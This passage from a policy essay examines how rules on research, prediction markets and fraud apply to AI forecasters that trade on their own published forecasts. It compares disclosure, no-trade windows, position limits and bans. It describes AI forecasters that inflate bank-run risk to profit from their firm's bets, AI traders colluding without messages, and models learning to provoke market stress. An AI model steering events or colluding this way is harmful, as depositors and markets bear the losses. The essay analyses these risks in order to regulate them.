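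The current rule wouldn't cover most AI forecasts. It applies only to FINRA's member firms and covers research on the shares of individual companies. It exempts discussions of broad share indices, so it wouldn't cover Preseen's forecast of a Nasdaq crash even if Preseen were a member. A bare probability of a run on a bank probably isn't a research report either.

The American rules are also getting looser. Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* reports that the SEC has released 12 firms from extra restrictions they had accepted in a settlement over biased research, partly because FINRA's rule now addresses the same conflicts. FINRA may soon loosen that rule too, as its October 2026 agenda includes plans to streamline its research rules. It is also gathering views for guidance on how its rules apply to AI tools.

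### Rules for prediction markets

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American exchanges for event contracts, including Kalshi. In February 2026 it dropped a 2024 plan to prohibit several categories of contract. It asked for comments in March (*Prediction Markets*, 2026) and proposed a replacement in June (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026).

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December. It concerns contracts whose settlement depends on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*). The CFTC no longer treats these contracts as automatically forbidden, and will judge whether a given contract is against the public interest. An ordinary bank run does not fall into any of these categories.

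For other contracts, much depends on the exchange. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* sets out the exchange's main duties, which are to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, to watch for manipulation, and to protect traders from abuse. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* notes that contracts are especially vulnerable to manipulation when one person or a few people control the event. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that in September 2026 the CFTC gave exchanges a similar warning about bets on whether someone will say a certain word or attend an event.

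By this standard, a contract on a bank run looks safe because no small group controls thousands of depositors. That would change if most of them began following one AI forecaster. This could happen long after the exchange had approved the contract, so the exchange would have to reassess it as the forecaster's audience grew.

The CFTC has also begun to pursue insider trading. In February 2026 its enforcement staff publicised two cases of insider trading and fraud on Kalshi and, Dechert reports, reminded exchanges of their own duty to monitor trading. But Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that enforcement has depended on whether someone misused confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The CFTC's enforcement director has promised to bring insider-trading cases only against people who tip or trade with misappropriated information,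 according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Leaders Set Enforcement Priorities, Press Exchanges on Insider Trading and Manipulation*.

A firm that buys contracts and then publishes its own forecast has not misappropriated anything, because the forecast belongs to the firm. The conduct in *Capital Gains* would therefore not count as insider trading under this policy, and the CFTC would have to treat it as fraud or manipulation.

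Two other measures could help detect or discourage such conduct. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) covers a reporting rule for contracts on which traders put up the full possible loss in advance. The rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting starts on 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. On 3 December the CFTC also proposed restrictions on advertising, including promotion by influencers who don't disclose that an exchange is paying them. In Gayed's summary, the proposal covers how firms sell prediction markets to the public, not a forecaster's own bets.

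### When nobody intends the harm

De Silva (2026) points out in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* that the CFTC's general rule against fraud and manipulation, Rule 180.1, follows the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Under either rule, the regulator has to prove that someone acted intentionally or recklessly. This may be impossible with a system that learns from results.

Suppose a firm compares two models that forecast bank runs and keeps the one that earns its trading desk more money. It ends up with a model that exaggerates the danger at banks where the firm has bet on a run. Depositors lose as much as they would have in a deliberate fraud, even though no employee decided to frighten them and the model may never have reasoned about them.

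American antitrust law may also not cover some collusion between AI traders. It forbids agreements between competitors to restrain trade, but generally allows each firm to adapt to what its rivals do. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, AI speculators earned extra profits without communicating, so an investigator would find no messages to use as evidence of an agreement.

The gap is narrower than these examples suggest, because staff are arguably reckless if they keep publishing after learning from a test that the forecasts follow the firm's holdings. But this gives a firm a legal reason not to run the test. A rule that depends on what a firm knew therefore works best alongside a duty to test.

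Such duties already exist and don't depend on intent. The adviser in *Capital Gains* had to disclose its trades whether or not it meant to deceive anyone, and FINRA's members must have reasonable safeguards in place before anything goes wrong. The difficulty over intent mostly affects punishment.

### Liability for effects, or duties for the firm?

A simple rule that holds the firm liable for the effects of its forecasts, whatever anyone intended, would punish accurate warnings. In the running example, where the real chance of a run is q(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, an honest forecast of 37.5% makes a run more likely than a forecast of zero does. A firm that had to pay for each run could therefore save money by publishing a forecast that is too low.

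A fine for each run works exactly like a bet against runs. A fine worth one Brier point sets k to −1. There are then about three fewer runs per hundred banks than with no fine, but the forecast depositors read is half the true risk.

A court could instead take away only what the firm gained from its influence. This would resemble Boutilier's compensation rule, which cancels a forecaster's stake in the outcome. The firm that buys contracts at 37.5 cents and publishes 50% would lose the 2.5 cents per contract that comes from frightening depositors, but keep its profit from skill. The court would need to separate the two kinds of profit, which usually requires an experiment that only the firm can run.

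The other main answer is to place duties on the firm that deploys the system. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that performative prediction creates new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers. They say researchers on algorithmic ethics have focused on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to systems that steer events, and they call on the field to investigate and manage performative predictions.

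Of the groups listed, the deployer is in the best position to act because it decides when to publish, knows what it holds and can withhold forecasts at random to measure their influence. A regulator could require the deployer to keep a timestamped log of every forecast, test whether its holdings affect its forecasts, and show that trading profits were not used to train or select the forecaster. The regulator would not need to prove what anyone intended.

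Responsibility is easier to assign when a system can't learn. Grigera Naón reports that the trading agents on the investing app Public can't trade outside the conditions a customer has approved. If one does harm, the approved plan shows what the customer chose. A system that keeps learning from its results leaves no such record, so the law would have to specify in advance who is responsible.

In 2023 the SEC proposed a duty of roughly this kind for brokers and investment advisers. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the proposal was meant to stop firms from using predictive analytics, including AI, to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefit the firm at the investors' expense. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 other proposals. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*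 (2025), the agency would have to issue a new proposal before taking any future action. The 2023 proposal would have protected investors in their dealings with a firm, so it may not have helped depositors who read a public forecast.

The case for caution is that forecasts are useful and somebody has to pay for them. Cornerstone Research says that producing information drives price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what people know. A firm that can't profit from its research may do less of it. A warning can also prevent harm. In the earlier example of a self-defeating forecast, an honest forecast of 40% leads to 20 fewer runs per hundred banks than a forecast of zero.

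In the United States, free speech is a further reason to regulate trading first and publishing second. Limiting what the publisher may hold would leave it free to publish whatever it believes, while banning forecasts would raise the First Amendment question that the majority in *Lowe* avoided.

### What each remedy would have to detect

The practical remedies differ most in what an overseer would have to find out.

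| Remedy | What an overseer must detect | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of positions | Everything the firm holds that gains or loses from the event | Readers act on the forecast anyway |
| No-trade window around publication | Exact times of forecasts and trades | The firm keeps an old position throughout |
| Position limit | Total holdings across exchanges and related assets | A small holding is enough when feedback is strong |
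| Ban on both publishing and trading | Hidden links between a publisher and a trader | The forecaster still steers events to improve its score |
| Monitoring for similar models | Which models firms use, and whether they make the same errors | One firm's conflict of interest goes unnoticed |

Disclosure is the easiest option, and FutureSearch already lists its holdings beside its forecasts. It helps professional traders, who can allow for a conflict of interest. It helps depositors much less, because even a depositor who distrusts a forecast about their bank may withdraw money, expecting others to believe it. Disclosure could also make a forecast more persuasive if readers take the firm's holdings as a sign of confidence.

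A no-trade window targets the most profitable kind of distortion, which comes from selling as soon as the price follows the forecast. If the firm must wait until other traders have corrected the price, selling is worth no more than holding to settlement. In the running example with k = 1, the window cuts the system's best forecast from 100% to 50% and the share of banks that suffer runs from 50% to 40%. It removes most of the distortion but doesn't affect the gain from changing the event itself.

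FINRA's quiet periods suit analysts who write occasional reports, but an AI system that updates its forecasts every hour would always be inside a one-day window. The rule would effectively ban the system from trading while it publishes forecasts. A regulator could apply the window only to large changes in a forecast, but the firm could then avoid the window by changing its forecast in many small steps.

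Position limits are hard to set because the right limit depends on how much the firm values accuracy. Suppose the regulator wants to stop a position from moving the forecast by more than one percentage point, and the firm holds its contracts to settlement. In the running example, k can then be at most 0.06. This limits the firm to 60 contracts if it values a full Brier point at $1,000, and to 60,000 if it values one at $1 million. If depositors responded twice as strongly to the forecast, the limit would have to be one-sixth as large.

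The firm could also avoid a limit on event contracts by betting against the bank's shares. The CFTC's new identity data should help it add up a trader's event contracts, but the SEC oversees shares, so the two regulators would have to combine their records. Neither would see unpublished forecasts unless the firm had to keep them.

A ban on both publishing forecasts and trading on them gives the clearest protection against conflicts of interest, but it is also the easiest rule to evade. A publisher could sell a hedge fund early access to its forecasts without trading itself. To enforce the ban, the overseer would have to trace the publisher's owners, its staff's trading accounts and the customers who receive forecasts first. The ban might also lead the best forecasters to stop publishing if trading pays better, and the public would then learn what they know only through market prices.

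For most events, a sensible starting point would be disclosure, a log of all forecasts and a no-trading window around large changes to a forecast. The case for a ban is stronger for forecasts of bank runs, because readers have good reason to act on bad news and the damage falls on people who never chose to follow the forecaster.

### Systems that share a model

Rules that apply to each firm separately don't address errors that many firms share. Ten firms could disclose their positions and stay within their limits while relying on the same general-purpose model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging all ten forecasts would reduce the error less than averaging two independent ones, so readers who saw ten similar numbers would be much too confident in them.

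Meng and Chen argue that this risk comes from shared training data and similar designs, so an overseer can't find it just by looking for overlapping positions. In their model, markets can be calm from day to day while the risk of a severe crash is high, so low volatility doesn't show that markets are safe. They cite an industry survey in which about 91% of hedge funds used or planned to use AI tools. That figure is weak evidence of similarity, because two funds can use the same tool for different work.

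A better check would be for the regulator to ask each large forecaster which underlying model it uses, give them all the same new questions, and compare their errors. The regulator would have to keep the answers private until the events were over, because publishing them earlier would add to the influence the test is meant to measure.

Central banks have paid more attention to this risk than to conflicts of interest. According to Meng and Chen, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund warned between 2019 and 2024 that AI could make financial institutions behave alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned that AI models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and then act to make them more likely.
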